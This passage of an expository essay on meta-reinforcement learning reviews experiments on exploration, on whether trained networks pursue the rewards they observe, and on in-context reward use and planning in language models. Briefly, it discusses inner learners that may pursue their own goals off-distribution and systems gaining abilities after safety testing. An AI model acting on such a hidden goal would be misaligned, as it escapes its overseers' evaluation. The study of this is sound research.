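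The two categories blur into each other, as the same participant acknowledged. A machine with two possible settings is easy to classify, because one fact determines how it behaves. The random decision processes in Duan's experiments are harder to classify, because they had 50 combinations of state and action, each with its own average reward and probabilities for what came next. The training program drew these numbers at random, so the network had almost certainly never seen the same process before. Most people would say the network learned how the process works, though we could also say it located the process within a huge family.

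The Bayesian equations don't determine where identifying a task ends and acquiring a skill begins, because P(τ | h) covers both. With a broad enough prior, we can describe acquiring almost any skill as finding out which task one faces. It may be more useful to ask how much of successful behavior depends on information from the trial. On the simplest slot machines, the network needs to learn only which arm is better. In an unfamiliar maze it needs to find a route, and in AdA's game worlds it may need to discover several hidden rules and how to combine them.

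The distinction matters when a safety argument depends on a system lacking some ability, because a system that can learn new skills during use may acquire that ability after testing. Restricting a system to task location might not help much, since we could misjudge how widely its existing knowledge applies.

### Tasks outside the prior

The one-objective view is least informative about tasks outside the prior. The equation for J weights each history by P(h), its probability in training. Suppose arm A always paid 1 or nothing in training, and a new machine pays −3. No training trial contained that payout, so P(h) is zero for any history that includes it, and the network's response to it does not affect J. A network that switches arms and one that keeps pulling A can therefore both maximize J, and both may match the Bayes-optimal solution on every history that training could produce.

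An unfamiliar task can also produce histories that were possible in training. If A's payout rate drops to 20%, any sequence of wins and losses could still have occurred in training, though a long run of losses was very unlikely. The Bayes-optimal policy still puts A's rate at 55%, because its prior allowed no other rate. If B looks worse than that, the policy will keep choosing A. It is maximizing expected reward under a false belief, though its behavior resembles a preference for A itself. A real network could behave differently, because very rare histories affect J so little that training may barely shape the response to them.

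Both views of the inner learner can therefore be right about the same network. Shah's argument and the Bayesian derivation explain its behavior on the tasks it was trained on, without assuming it has its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues worry mainly about unfamiliar tasks, where J may not determine what the network does. If its behavior there consistently serves some goal, we would need to explain that by how the network generalizes.

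Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, describe Bayes-optimal agents as *ambiguity-neutral*, meaning that they act in new situations as if they knew the probabilities involved. The researchers changed the training so that agents could recognize when they did not know these probabilities. In their illustration, an agent gets advice from a committee whose members tend to disagree in novel situations, and it learns from experience how to act when they do. Agents trained this way became sensitive to ambiguity and were no longer Bayes-optimal in the usual sense. They could learn this response because the modified training exposed them to novelty, unlike ordinary meta-training on a fixed prior.

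## What makes the network explore

If the Bayesian account is right, a network trained on total reward explores only because information raises its later reward. In the two-arm example, trying the unknown arm raised the expected total by less than 1%, so a network could easily fail to learn to try it. Wang and colleagues built a slot machine on which exploring nearly doubles the total reward.

### The informative arm

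The machine has eleven arms, each with a fixed payout. One of the first ten, the target, pays 5, and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh arm pays between 0.1 and 1, and its payout reveals the target. For example, a payout of 0.2 means that the second arm pays 5. The target changes from trial to trial, but the informative arm is always the eleventh. Each trial lasts five pulls.

For a single pull, the informative arm is a poor choice. It pays 0.55 on average, while an arm picked at random from the other ten pays (5 + 9 × 1) / 10 = 1.4. But a player who pulls it first and then pulls the target four times can expect

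0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55

Another player might try the ten arms in turn and stay with the target after finding it. This player's total is 25 if the first arm is the target, 21 if the second is, then 17, 13 and 9 for the next three, and 5 in the half of cases where five pulls don't find it. The average is 11.0. Even in a trial of two pulls, the informative arm is the better first pull, with an expected total of 5.55 compared with 3.2 for trying the arms in turn.

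The trained network pulled the informative arm first and then pulled only the target arm. Thompson sampling, which had the true prior, searched through the possible targets instead. UCB did worse because it tried every arm once, even when it found the target early.

The informative arm never gives a reward above 1, so a network that always picked the arm with the highest expected immediate reward would not start with it. During training, rewards from later pulls must have influenced which arm the network learned to pull first. This explains why the outer loop favored exploration, but the trained network could still be exploring for a different reason, or for no reason.

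### A means or an end

Several kinds of network would make these five pulls. One might compare expected totals and choose the highest, 20.55. Another might seek information for its own sake. It would also leave the informative arm after one pull, because a second pull reveals nothing new. A third might have learned only to pull the eleventh arm first and then whichever arm the payout indicates.

A network that is told it has only one pull should choose one of the ten ordinary arms if it explores for the sake of later reward, and the informative eleventh arm if it seeks information. Wang and colleagues' network receives the number of the current pull, but not the number remaining. Its first input would be the same in a one-pull trial as in a five-pull trial, so it would pull the eleventh arm and earn 0.55 on average. A perfect reward maximizer that expected four more pulls would do the same,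 so a one-pull test, which Wang and colleagues don't report, would not show why their network explores.

A fairer test would use a network that receives the number of remaining pulls as input and was trained on trials of various lengths. Researchers could then test it on lengths that were not in its training. They could also add an arm whose payout reveals something new but useless, such as the color of the machine. A network that explores only to earn reward should ignore that arm if pulling it would reduce its total reward at all.

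The Adaptive Agent (AdA) comes closer to meeting these conditions, because it receives the number of episodes left and its training trials varied in length. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* also reports tests of AdA on numbers of episodes not used in training. If AdA gives up early reward for information, it should score lower in its first episode when several more follow than when none do.

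In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) report that, according to AdA's developers, the agent always maximized the return of the current episode. That would rule out sacrificing reward in one episode to earn more in later ones. Norman and Clune suggest, but did not test, that AdA may struggle to forgo reward and that its success might depend on tasks that don't require this. The tasks themselves may also explain this behavior. AdA's tasks give reward only while the goal is satisfied, so an agent that doesn't yet know how to reach the goal has little reward to lose by experimenting. Exploring may therefore be the best way to earn reward in the first episode too.

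### Changing what the outer loop rewards

The outer objective in RL² counts reward from every episode in a trial. Other methods change this objective to encourage exploration, and their results show how closely the learned behavior follows the change.

Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, exempt some early episodes. In their method, E-RL², the network still receives the rewards from these exploratory episodes as inputs, but the outer loop treats them as zero when it updates the weights. The return that follows step i becomes

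Rᵢ = Σⱼ γʲ · rⱼ · χⱼ

where j runs from i to the end of the trial, and χⱼ is 0 in exploratory episodes and 1 in the others. Reward in an exploratory episode is thus purely information.

Stadie and colleagues tested this on Krazy World, a family of grid worlds with eight types of tile. Some tiles give reward, some kill the agent, and others block it or make it slide. The colors and the effects of actions can change from world to world, so the agent has to find out what each tile does. RL² consistently found one rewarding tile and then stopped exploring. E-RL² had the best final score of the four methods tested. However, the researchers let the agent explore for three episodes and scored only the next two, so they judged RL² on a different quantity from the one it was trained to maximize.

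Not counting reward from exploratory episodes has drawbacks. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* notes that it makes reward sparser, though it may help when the pursuit of immediate reward prevents useful exploration. Norman and Clune point out that the outer loop must also assign credit to the exploratory episode that made a later success possible, and that the number of exploratory episodes is fixed in advance. Penalties in those episodes also don't count unless they affect later reward.

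Stadie and colleagues end by hoping that future work on intrinsic rewards will produce agents that "truly *want* to explore" rather than being forced to by their objectives. E-RL² credits exploration only through the reward collected in later episodes.

Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, do give credit for information. Their method, DREAM, aims at high reward in every episode after a first exploratory one. (Norman and Clune class it as "final-episode-reward" meta-RL, but it can have several later episodes.) It trains two policies:

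1. Every training task has an identifying number. DREAM learns to turn this number into a description z, and an exploitation policy learns to earn reward when given z. A penalty on the amount of information in z removes details that don't help.
2. An exploration policy, which doesn't see the number, earns reward for experience that makes z easier to infer.

The second policy's reward at step t is

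log q(z | τₜ₊₁) − log q(z | τₜ) − c

where τₜ is everything it has seen by step t, q is the probability that a learned decoder assigns to z, and c is a small cost per step. On a new task, the decoder infers z from the exploratory episode and passes it to the exploitation policy.

DREAM's exploration policy is therefore trained to gain information, and the penalty in the first step determines which information it seeks. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid. Colored buses led to places near the possible goals, gray buses led nowhere useful, and the destinations differed from task to task. DREAM rode the colored buses to learn where they went and ignored the gray ones. When Liu and colleagues removed the penalty, the agent wasted its exploration on gray buses, which gave it new but useless information, and earned low returns.

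E-RL² did no better on the bus task than an agent that doesn't explore. It skipped the helpful buses and walked to the goal. In another version, a map showed where the buses went, but E-RL² didn't learn to visit the map either. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a circular dependency between learning to explore and learning to use what exploration reveals. The outer loop can reinforce reading the map only if the agent earns more reward afterwards, but an agent that has never read the map has had no chance to learn to use it. Ignoring rewards during exploration keeps the agent from being penalized immediately for exploring, but doesn't solve this problem.

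HyperX, from Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, keeps all the task reward and adds bonuses during meta-training. Zintgraf and colleagues distinguish *task-exploration*, which the trained network does on a new task, from *meta-exploration*, in which the outer loop tries out different ways of exploring. The bonuses are for meta-exploration. One rewards unfamiliar combinations of a state and a belief about the task, and the other rewards visits to places where the system still predicts states or rewards badly. The outer loop maximizes

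E[ Σₜ ( γᵗ · rₜ + λ₁ · noveltyₜ + λ₂ · errorₜ ) ]

and the researchers gradually reduce λ₁ and λ₂ so that the agent does not keep chasing novelty after training.

In the Treasure Mountain task, a treasure lies somewhere on a circle. The agent can walk around the circle until it finds the treasure, or accept a higher time penalty to climb a mountain from which it can see the location. Climbing gives the higher expected return. RL² always learned to walk around. HyperX learned to climb, look and go straight to the treasure in all ten training runs. Partway through training, however, it climbed the mountain and stayed there, because the prediction-error bonus was high at the top. A network frozen at that stage would presumably have kept climbing without using what it saw to reach the treasure, which is about as close as these experiments come to exploration for its own sake.

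A second experiment helps to identify what RL² lacked. A simulated cheetah-like robot had to run either forward or backward, without knowing which, and earned reward for running the right way only once it was far enough from its starting point. HyperX achieved an average return of 819.6, and RL² achieved −0.7. Another agent received a perfectly calculated belief about the direction but still failed, with a return of −3.0, because it had never found a strategy for using that belief. Adding the novelty bonus raised its return to 824.

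| Method | Reward in early episodes | Added reward for exploring | Exploration in the tests above |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | Counts | None | Paid for the informative arm, but stopped at the first rewarding tile and avoided the mountain |
| E-RL² | Treated as zero | None | Explored more in Krazy World, but skipped the buses and the map |
| DREAM | Doesn't count | Information that helps in later episodes | Rode useful buses and ignored useless ones |
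| HyperX | Counts | Novelty and prediction error, reduced during training | Climbed the mountain and used the view |

### How training can teach a network to avoid exploring

Norman and Clune argue that a network trained on total reward can learn to avoid exploration even when exploring would earn it much more. This happens when exploring lowers immediate reward and raises total reward only if the network reliably exploits what it finds. Early in training, the network's choices are close to random, so it doesn't reliably return to a good arm after finding one, and exploring lowers its total reward. The outer loop therefore makes exploration less likely, and the network then gets little of the experience that could teach it to exploit.

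The first test is a slot machine with ten arms and 100 pulls. The first arm always pays 0.5. Each of the others has its own average payout, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and individual payouts vary around that average. The best of these nine arms usually pays well over 0.5, so finding it is worth some early losses. Yet in four of five training runs, RL² learned to pull only the first arm, which earned exactly 50. In an easier version where the first arm paid nothing, RL² explored well, and its average total was more than twice as high.

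The second test, Dark Treasure Rooms, uses a 9 × 9 grid with eight hidden objects. The agent gets ten episodes of nine steps in each room and sees only its own coordinates. In the hard version, each object gives a reward between −4 and 2, with every value equally likely. A first visit to an object costs 1 on average. One object in three is worth revisiting, and it gives 1 on average each time, so the expected gain from finding an object and revisiting it n times if it is good is

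−1 + n / 3

Exploring therefore pays only if the agent would return to a good object more than three times. An agent that finds one in the first episode has nine episodes left, so it must succeed in more than a third of them. In the easier version, rewards range from 0 to 2 and exploring costs nothing. These are the average total rewards:

| Method | Bandit, first arm pays 0 | Bandit, first arm pays 0.5 | Rooms, rewards 0 to 2 | Rooms, rewards −4 to 2 |
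|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | 117.9 | 56.1 | 7.2 | 0.2 |
| HyperX | – | – | 7.5 | −0.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 122.7 | 123.3 | – | – |
| First-Explore | 128.4 | 127.7 | 11.1 | 2.0 |

First-Explore, Norman and Clune's method, trains one policy to explore and another to exploit, and the two share most of a transformer. The exploit policy learns to get a high return in a single episode. The explore policy learns only from episodes after which the exploit policy achieves a new best return, and the explore policy's own reward doesn't count. After training, the researchers test different numbers of exploration episodes and choose the one that gives the highest total return. On the bandit, the combined system's average payout was close to zero for about ten pulls, then rose sharply to nearly the best possible.

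First-Explore's lead over RL² doesn't come entirely from its treatment of exploration, since it also did better on the easy versions and used a different training algorithm. RL²'s own results across versions are stronger evidence, because its performance collapsed when exploration reduced reward. More training didn't help in the treasure rooms, where RL² quickly learned to stay still.

HyperX's bonuses made its agent move around more in those rooms early in training, but as the bonuses faded, the agent learned to stay mostly still. Running HyperX for ten times as long only delayed this. Norman and Clune say that HyperX deals with rewards that are hard to find, while their tasks discourage exploration. The difference may be partly one of degree, because climbing Treasure Mountain also reduced reward. A temporary bonus can apparently get an agent to keep exploring if the agent learns to use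 what it finds before the bonus disappears.

Wang's network learned to pull the informative arm even though that arm also pays less than the alternatives, so RL² can sometimes learn to give up immediate reward. One possible reason is that even clumsy exploitation makes the informative arm worthwhile. Suppose a network pulls it first, uses the clue on a share q of its four remaining pulls, and otherwise picks at random from the ten ordinary arms. Its expected total is

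0.55 + 4 × [ 5q + 1.4 × (1 − q) ] = 6.15 + 14.4q

Picking at random from the ordinary arms on all five pulls earns an average of 7, so the informative arm becomes worthwhile once q reaches about 6%. If the network has already learned to search the ordinary arms in turn, which earns an average of 11.0, q must reach about 34%. The order in which a network learns these skills could therefore determine whether it ever learns to explore.

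The outer algorithm may also have helped. Wang and colleagues added a bonus for randomness in the network's choices and reduced it to zero during training. This probably kept the network trying all eleven arms long enough to discover how useful the clue was.

An objective that favors exploration thus doesn't necessarily produce it. On Norman and Clune's bandit, total reward favors exploring, since Thompson sampling earned 123.3 and pulling only the first arm gives 50. But the outer loop learns only from what the current network does, and early in training exploring appeared worse than not exploring. The Bayesian account assumes that training converges on the optimal policy, but in four of these five runs it converged on a different one.

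This also makes it harder to infer an objective from behavior. The outer objective of those four networks contained no penalty for risk, and the same objective produced a good explorer when the first arm gave no reward. Yet someone who watched one of the four pull the same arm a hundred times might conclude that it was designed to avoid risk.

First-Explore avoids this trap by ignoring the explore policy's own reward, but Norman and Clune warn that such a policy could be unsafe in the physical world because penalties barely affect it. For example, a kitchen robot trying a new recipe might make mistakes that endanger people, despite negative rewards for doing so. Norman and Clune suggest training the explore policy to avoid safety risks as well as to find useful information.

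### Exploration copied from a teacher

When a network learns by imitation, its exploration comes from the behavior it was trained to predict. In RL², exploring can lead to a higher score in the outer loop, but the algorithm distillation loss rewards only accurate prediction. If the teacher explores to earn reward later, the student can reproduce its actions without having that aim.

On Wang's machine, for example, a network distilled from complete records of UCB should learn to try the arms one after another, even after finding the target. A network distilled from Wang's trained network should pull the informative arm first and the target from then on. Both distilled networks would be trained with the same form of loss and have the same kinds of reward in their inputs, but the second would explore far more efficiently.

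The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict the best action for each task, which on this machine is always to pull the target. The informative arm is never the correct answer in its training data, so an ideal version of the model would never pull it. The model would instead search the ordinary arms as Thompson sampling does and average 11.0 over five pulls, a little over half of what Wang's strategy earns.

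Liu and colleagues show the same limitation on their bus task. They calculated the return of a perfect Thompson sampler, with the true posterior and the best policy for every task, and it was still below the optimum. The sampler always acts as if its guess about the task were correct, and an agent that already knows where the buses go has no reason to look at a map, so the sampler never looks at it.

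## Whether the trained network pursues the reward it observes

A network that copies a teacher's exploration may not have the same aim as the teacher. A network may also use the rewards it observes without pursuing them.

Suppose the left arm of a slot machine has just paid 1. This number could play three roles in the network that receives it:

- It could be *evidence* about which task this is, because machines with a good left arm pay on the left more often.
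- It could be a *learning signal* that changes later behavior directly, by making the network more likely to repeat what it just did.
- It could be a *goal*, so that the network chooses actions because it expects them to bring more such numbers.

The reward a network observes can be both a goal it pursues and evidence about which action to take. A network that pursues reward needs evidence about where to find it, and evidence that the left arm of a bandit is good will lead it to pull that arm again. Researchers can try to separate the two roles by tampering with the reward input of a network whose weights are frozen.

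Removing the reward tests whether the network needs the information in it. If performance stays the same, the other inputs must have been enough.

Flipping the observed reward, so that a payout of 1 appears as 0 and 0 as 1, keeps the information but reverses its apparent meaning. If the left arm pays 75% of the time and the right arm 25%, the network will observe 25% for the left and 75% for the right. A network that ignores reward will play as before. One that uses reward in any of the three roles will settle on the right arm and earn a third as much as it would on the left. Flipping can therefore show that reward affects behavior, but not which of the three roles it plays.

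The best test of whether a network pursues reward is to make the reward input conflict with another cue about which actions are rewarded. If a lamp above each arm lit up during training whenever that arm gave a reward, researchers could then make the lamp and the reward input disagree and see which one the network follows. This test isn't conclusive, because a network that follows the reward input may just treat it as more reliable evidence of which arm is rewarded. In Shah's experiment with colored spheres, the agent followed the other cue, the bot, and was penalized repeatedly.

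### Evidence from small networks

Wang and colleagues ran the removal test on their recurrent networks. Without the reward input, performance fell to chance on every bandit task, even when one arm gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. But no network could have done better, whatever its goal, because its only remaining inputs were its own last action and the number of the pull, and neither depends on which arm is good.

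Their slot machines with changing odds, on which the network's fitted learning rate was higher when the odds changed quickly, reveal more about how it uses a payout. One arm paid with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. The network could tell how quickly p was changing only from the payouts. The Rescorla-Wagner model updates an arm's estimated value V after a reward r by

V ← V + α (r − V)

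where α is the learning rate. If V is 0.5 and the arm pays nothing, V falls to 0.4 when α is 0.2, but to 0.15 when α is 0.7. As a check, the researchers fitted the same models to the choices of a real Rescorla-Wagner learner with a fixed rate. Letting the rate vary did not improve that fit, so the fitting method had not created the difference.

The network also had less regret than the Rescorla-Wagner learner with the best fixed learning rate for these machines, which was 0.5. Evidently the same payout could affect its choices a lot or a little, depending on how fast earlier payouts indicated the machines were changing, which would not happen with a fixed tendency to repeat rewarded actions. The network behaved as if rewards were evidence about which arm was better and how long that was likely to last.

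The "two-step task", which Wang and colleagues adapted from neuroscience, more clearly separates evidence from a simple learning signal. In each episode, the network first chooses between two actions. Action 1 leads to state X 75% of the time and to state Y otherwise, while action 2 has the reverse probabilities. One state gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the other does so with probability 0.1. The better state varies from trial to trial, but the effects of the actions stay the same.

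Suppose the network chooses action 2, lands in X, which is the less likely outcome, and gets a reward. If reward just strengthens the action that preceded it, the network should choose action 2 again. But the reward is also evidence that X is the good state, and action 1 is more likely to lead to X. Starting from even odds, one reward in X raises the probability that X is good to 0.9. Action 1 then has an expected reward of 0.66, compared with 0.34 for action 2.

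The network tended to switch in such cases. Neuroscientists usually interpret this pattern as *model-based* control, in which an agent chooses actions by predicting their results, whereas *model-free* control relies on stored values of actions. The outer algorithm was model-free, so it seemed to have produced a different kind of inner procedure.

Wang and colleagues were cautious about this reading because a model-free system can produce the same pattern if it represents the situation suitably, and they suspected that their network did so. For example, the network could choose action 1 after a reward in X or no reward in Y, and action 2 otherwise. This rule switches actions in the right cases without looking ahead. They thought networks trained on more varied tasks might develop something closer to planning, and cited recurrent networks that had learned to approximate dynamic programming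 on random mazes.

The experiments therefore support the view that these small networks use reward as evidence. They don't show whether reward is also a goal, because the reward the networks observed was always the quantity that the outer loop had trained them to collect.

### Language models that see their own scores

A language model usually starts a task with far more knowledge than a slot-machine network, so it may not need the reward to tell a good attempt from a bad one. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argue that such models nevertheless perform reinforcement learning in context. After each attempt at a task, they added the attempt and its numerical score, labeled "Reward", to the prompt for the next attempt. In their main version, the prompt alternated between asking for a response completely different from all earlier attempts and one that would earn higher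 rewards.

One of their tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The model, GPT-4.1, had 50 attempts at each of 100 problems. A separate call to GPT-4.1 scored each step from 0 to 3 according to whether 24 still seemed reachable. With these scores in its prompt, the model solved 90% of the problems at least once. Taking the best of a set of independent attempts solved 49%. Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes its own answers in words, solved 47%, and Reflexion, in which it writes reflections on past attempts, solved 44%.

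The method also did well on other tasks:

- In ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, GPT-4.1 mini reached an average best score of 88 out of 100. Self-Refine reached 83 and independent attempts 75.
- In creative writing, an automated judge preferred its passages to Reflexion's 59% of the time and to the best of the independent attempts 94% of the time.
- On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the open model Qwen3-32B went from about 23% correct to 47%. When the same model used its reasoning mode, Self-Refine did slightly better, with 83% against 80%.

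Song and colleagues then removed parts of the method. Performance dropped when they set every reward to zero and when they kept only the last three attempts in the prompt. It was also significantly worse when they asked for different attempts without showing any rewards. In the Game of 24, however, setting rewards to zero added false information as well as removing true information. A zero in that task means that 24 is out of reach, so the altered prompt wrongly labeled every earlier step as hopeless. Song and colleagues did not test flipped or random scores.

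In one test, GPT-4.1 mini had to write the abstracts of 30 papers from their titles. The papers were published after its training data ended, so it couldn't have memorized them. The reward was ROUGE-recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44 and Reflexion 0.46, while the method with rewards reached 0.59 over 200 attempts. This suggests the model used the scores to find out what the abstracts contained. However, recall doesn't penalize extra words, so longer abstracts could raise the score too. The comparison also didn't include the same procedure with scrambled rewards.

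Kwon and colleagues cite Song's paper as an example of the claim they test. Their abstract mentions four benchmarks, but their paper reports results on three: HumanEval+, MBPP+ and ScienceWorld. The first two consist of short programming problems, scored by the share of tests that the program passes.

In the main experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B made 50 attempts at each programming problem and ten at each ScienceWorld task, with 40 tasks per benchmark and three random seeds. Attempts accumulated in memory, but on the programming problems the prompt showed at most ten earlier attempts, picked at random. The researchers compared true scores, flipped scores, random scores and no scores. In all four conditions, the model did better than with an empty prompt.

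Flipped scores gave slightly worse results than true ones on the programming problems. By the final attempt, results with true scores were higher than with random ones by 0.028 on MBPP+ and 0.005 on HumanEval+, on a scale from 0 to 1. On ScienceWorld, where final scores spanned about 80 points, results with true scores were 0.76 points lower than with random ones. None of these differences was statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval for ScienceWorld ran from −9.4 to 7.9 points, which does not rule out an effect as large as the five-point lead of Song's method over Self-Refine.

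The attempts a model accumulates can differ between conditions, so Kwon and colleagues also ran a test with the same five attempts in every prompt. They used six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on the two programming benchmarks. Of 360 combinations of model and task, 213 showed no improvement over an empty prompt. Another 133 improved, but no more with true scores than with random or flipped ones. Only 14, or 3.9%, did best with true scores.

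This count probably understates the effect of reward. If the scores made no difference and ties were rare, the model would have done best with true scores by chance in at least a third of the 147 cases that improved. It did so in fewer than a tenth, so ties must have been common, and the researchers counted every tie as insensitivity to reward. But a task on which the model does equally well in every condition provides little evidence about how it uses the scores.

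### What the model copies

Kwon and colleagues got closer to the mechanism by measuring how often Qwen-3.5-9B reproduced an attempt it had seen. They put ten attempts at a programming problem in the prompt and sampled 500 new answers in each condition. These are the rates at which the model repeated the worst-scoring and best-scoring attempts:

| Contents of the prompt | Worst attempt repeated | Best attempt repeated |
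|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without scores | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true scores | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Same, but with that attempt's score flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Showing the model an attempt made it more likely to repeat that attempt, even a bad one. True scores shifted the repetition rates in the direction that reinforcement learning would predict, and flipping a score shifted them back. Kwon and colleagues call the effect of scores small. Measured in the attempt's log-probability, it was at most about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt without changing its score raised the rate at which the model repeated it from 3.0% to 13.2%. Still, the model was about two-thirds more likely to repeat the best attempt with true scores than with no scores, although it rarely did so in either case.

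The quality of the attempts had little effect on the score. On MBPP, the average score was 0.245 with the original attempts in the prompt, 0.243 with their lines shuffled, and 0.242 with a random token inserted that broke the code. It fell to 0.122 when the attempts were at a different problem. Kwon and colleagues compare this with earlier work in which language models learned almost as well from examples with random labels as with correct ones. They conclude that the model is doing ordinary in-context learning, with the reward as one more label.

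### Whether the two studies conflict

Both studies found that models improve with more attempts, and saw signs that the models process the rewards. Song and colleagues randomly labeled attempts with rewards of 1 or 10 and examined Qwen3-32B's attention heads, the components that draw on earlier text. Of 2,048 heads, 597 attended significantly more to attempts with one reward than to those with the other, compared with about 102 expected by chance. This shows that the labels affect processing inside the model, but not that they improve its choices.

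The studies disagree about how much the improvement depends on the rewards. Their methods differ in ways that could explain this:

| | Song and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen-3.5-9B, with five others in the fixed-prompt test |
| Score shown | For each step in the Game of 24 and ScienceWorld; otherwise for the whole attempt | For the whole attempt |
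| Reward controls on performance | Zero or absent | Flipped, random or absent |
| Main measure in the control tests | Best result so far | Result of the current attempt |

The level of detail in the scores may be especially important. In Song's version of ScienceWorld, the prompt shows which action earned points, so the model can keep that action and change the rest, while Kwon's prompt gives only the total for each attempt. Wording may also matter, because when Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with words from "failure" to "success", flipping the words did reduce performance.

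The models may also have had other ways to judge the attempts. A model that can write programs can often recognize a plausible one without seeing its test score, but it can't infer from a title which words an unpublished abstract contains. If so, rewards matter when they provide information the model lacks. The results with shuffled and broken programs count against this explanation, because a model that judged programs closely should have performed worse when they were damaged.

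A direct test would repeat Song's Game of 24 and abstract-writing experiments with shuffled scores. If performance did not drop, Kwon's account would extend to the tasks where rewards seem to matter most.

Kwon's results with random rewards are also weaker evidence against reinforcement learning than they may seem, because some language models improve even when researchers update their weights by reinforcement learning on random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of the model OLMo-2 on identical responses with identical random rewards. One gained more on average than the other, so the outcome depended partly on the learner. The flipped scores and the repetition rates are better evidence.

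The dispute is partly about terms. Run and Ding count a model with fixed weights as doing in-context reinforcement learning if it uses its interaction history to infer the task and improve later actions. That history can include demonstrations and observed outcomes as well as rewards, so a model could meet their definition while making little use of the rewards.

The evidence suggests that observed rewards give language models a weak learning signal in Kwon's programming tasks and probably more useful information in some of Song's tasks. It doesn't establish that the models have reward as a goal. Song's prompts explicitly ask for higher rewards, so a model that seeks them may only be following instructions.

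### Value signals inside a language model

Researchers can also look inside a model for the quantities that reinforcement learning algorithms use. One is the *Q-value*, the expected future reward from taking an action in a given state. Another is the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error, which measures how much better or worse things turned out than expected:

δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

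Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. If an action has a Q-value of 5 and the episode then ends with a reward of 9, δ is 4. Many algorithms learn by moving Q(s, a) a little in the direction of δ.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for these quantities in Llama 3 70B, which had been trained to predict text. Llama played a text version of a two-step game for 30 episodes, with random actions in the first seven. It often found the best policy, and a Q-learning model fitted its choices better than a model that considered only immediate rewards.

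The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few active features. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error. This feature helped produce the behavior, since switching it off made Llama play worse and less like a Q-learner, while switching off a feature unrelated to the TD error did not make it play less like one.

In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents on a grid. It did better with the true rewards in the prompt than with random ones. Swapping the rewards' signs had a smaller effect than removing the rewards. This makes sense if Llama uses the rewards as evidence, because the goal is still the one square with a different number. Llama again had features that tracked Q-values and TD errors, but these values belonged to the agents it was predicting, so a model can evidently represent what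 is valuable to another agent without pursuing it.

Similar features appeared in a task with no rewards, in which Llama read a sequence of words produced by a random walk on a hidden network. The TD-like signal in this task tracked errors in predicting which words would come up later. Switching off one feature reduced Llama's accuracy in predicting the next word from 24.3% to 18.9%, when the best possible was 25%. TD-like signals are therefore evidence of how a model learns to predict, and the predictions may or may not concern reward.

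The outer algorithm explicitly trains networks like Wang's to predict future reward, so value estimates are even less surprising in them. Finding such an estimate does not show that the network chooses its actions to raise it.

### Whether the Bayesian objective leads to planning

Conjecture argued that RL² favors planning because its ideal solution weighs the best actions across many possible tasks. Conjecture also hoped that someone would look for a planning algorithm inside game-playing agents that behave as if they plan.

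Bush, Chung and colleagues did so with a recurrent agent of the same type in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The outer algorithm was model-free, and the agent had no built-in model of the game.

The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, to predict for each square whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. The predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and it replaced some that were blocked. By altering these representations, the researchers could steer the agent into forming and carrying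 out different plans.

This is much stronger evidence of planning than good play alone would be, but it doesn't specifically support Conjecture's Bayesian argument. The whole Sokoban board is visible and the rules are fixed, so there are no hidden tasks to average over. The network more likely plans because early mistakes can be irreversible.

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, studied a case closer to the argument. They used the Decision-Pretrained Transformer method to train a small transformer on records of exploration in grids and mazes. The ideal prediction under this method is the average that Conjecture describes. On new 5 × 5 grids, the transformer often went straight to the reward after seeing it once. It took shortcuts in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for a chance policy.

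Fang and Rajan found no sign that the network planned a path when it chose an action. Its choices depended on memories near its current position and near the goal, and it could still choose correctly when the researchers blocked its access to memories of the places in between. On the grids, it appeared to work out the direction of the goal and move that way. In branching mazes, it marked the route between the entrance and the reward while processing the record. It then followed the route from marked positions and headed back toward the entrance from anywhere else.

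The network didn't seem to follow stored values either. In the mazes, the researchers could recover reliable value estimates from its activations only within two or three steps of the reward. They contrast their findings with Wang's model-based interpretation, though they acknowledge that other settings may produce more conventional planning.

The transformer had no alternative routes to compare, because a branching maze has only one direct route between two points, though marking that route could still be called a form of planning. Its reward input indicated a location, and its training scored only whether it predicted the right action. This is consistent with the transformer using reward as evidence, and gives no reason to assume that reward was its goal.

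These two cases suggest that the demands of the task matter more for planning than the Bayesian form of the objective does. Even the Sokoban agent's planning leaves its goal ambiguous. Its plans put boxes on targets, which earned reward in training, so they fit both an agent that aims at reward and one that aims only at solving the puzzle.

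## What failures on unfamiliar tasks show about each level's objective

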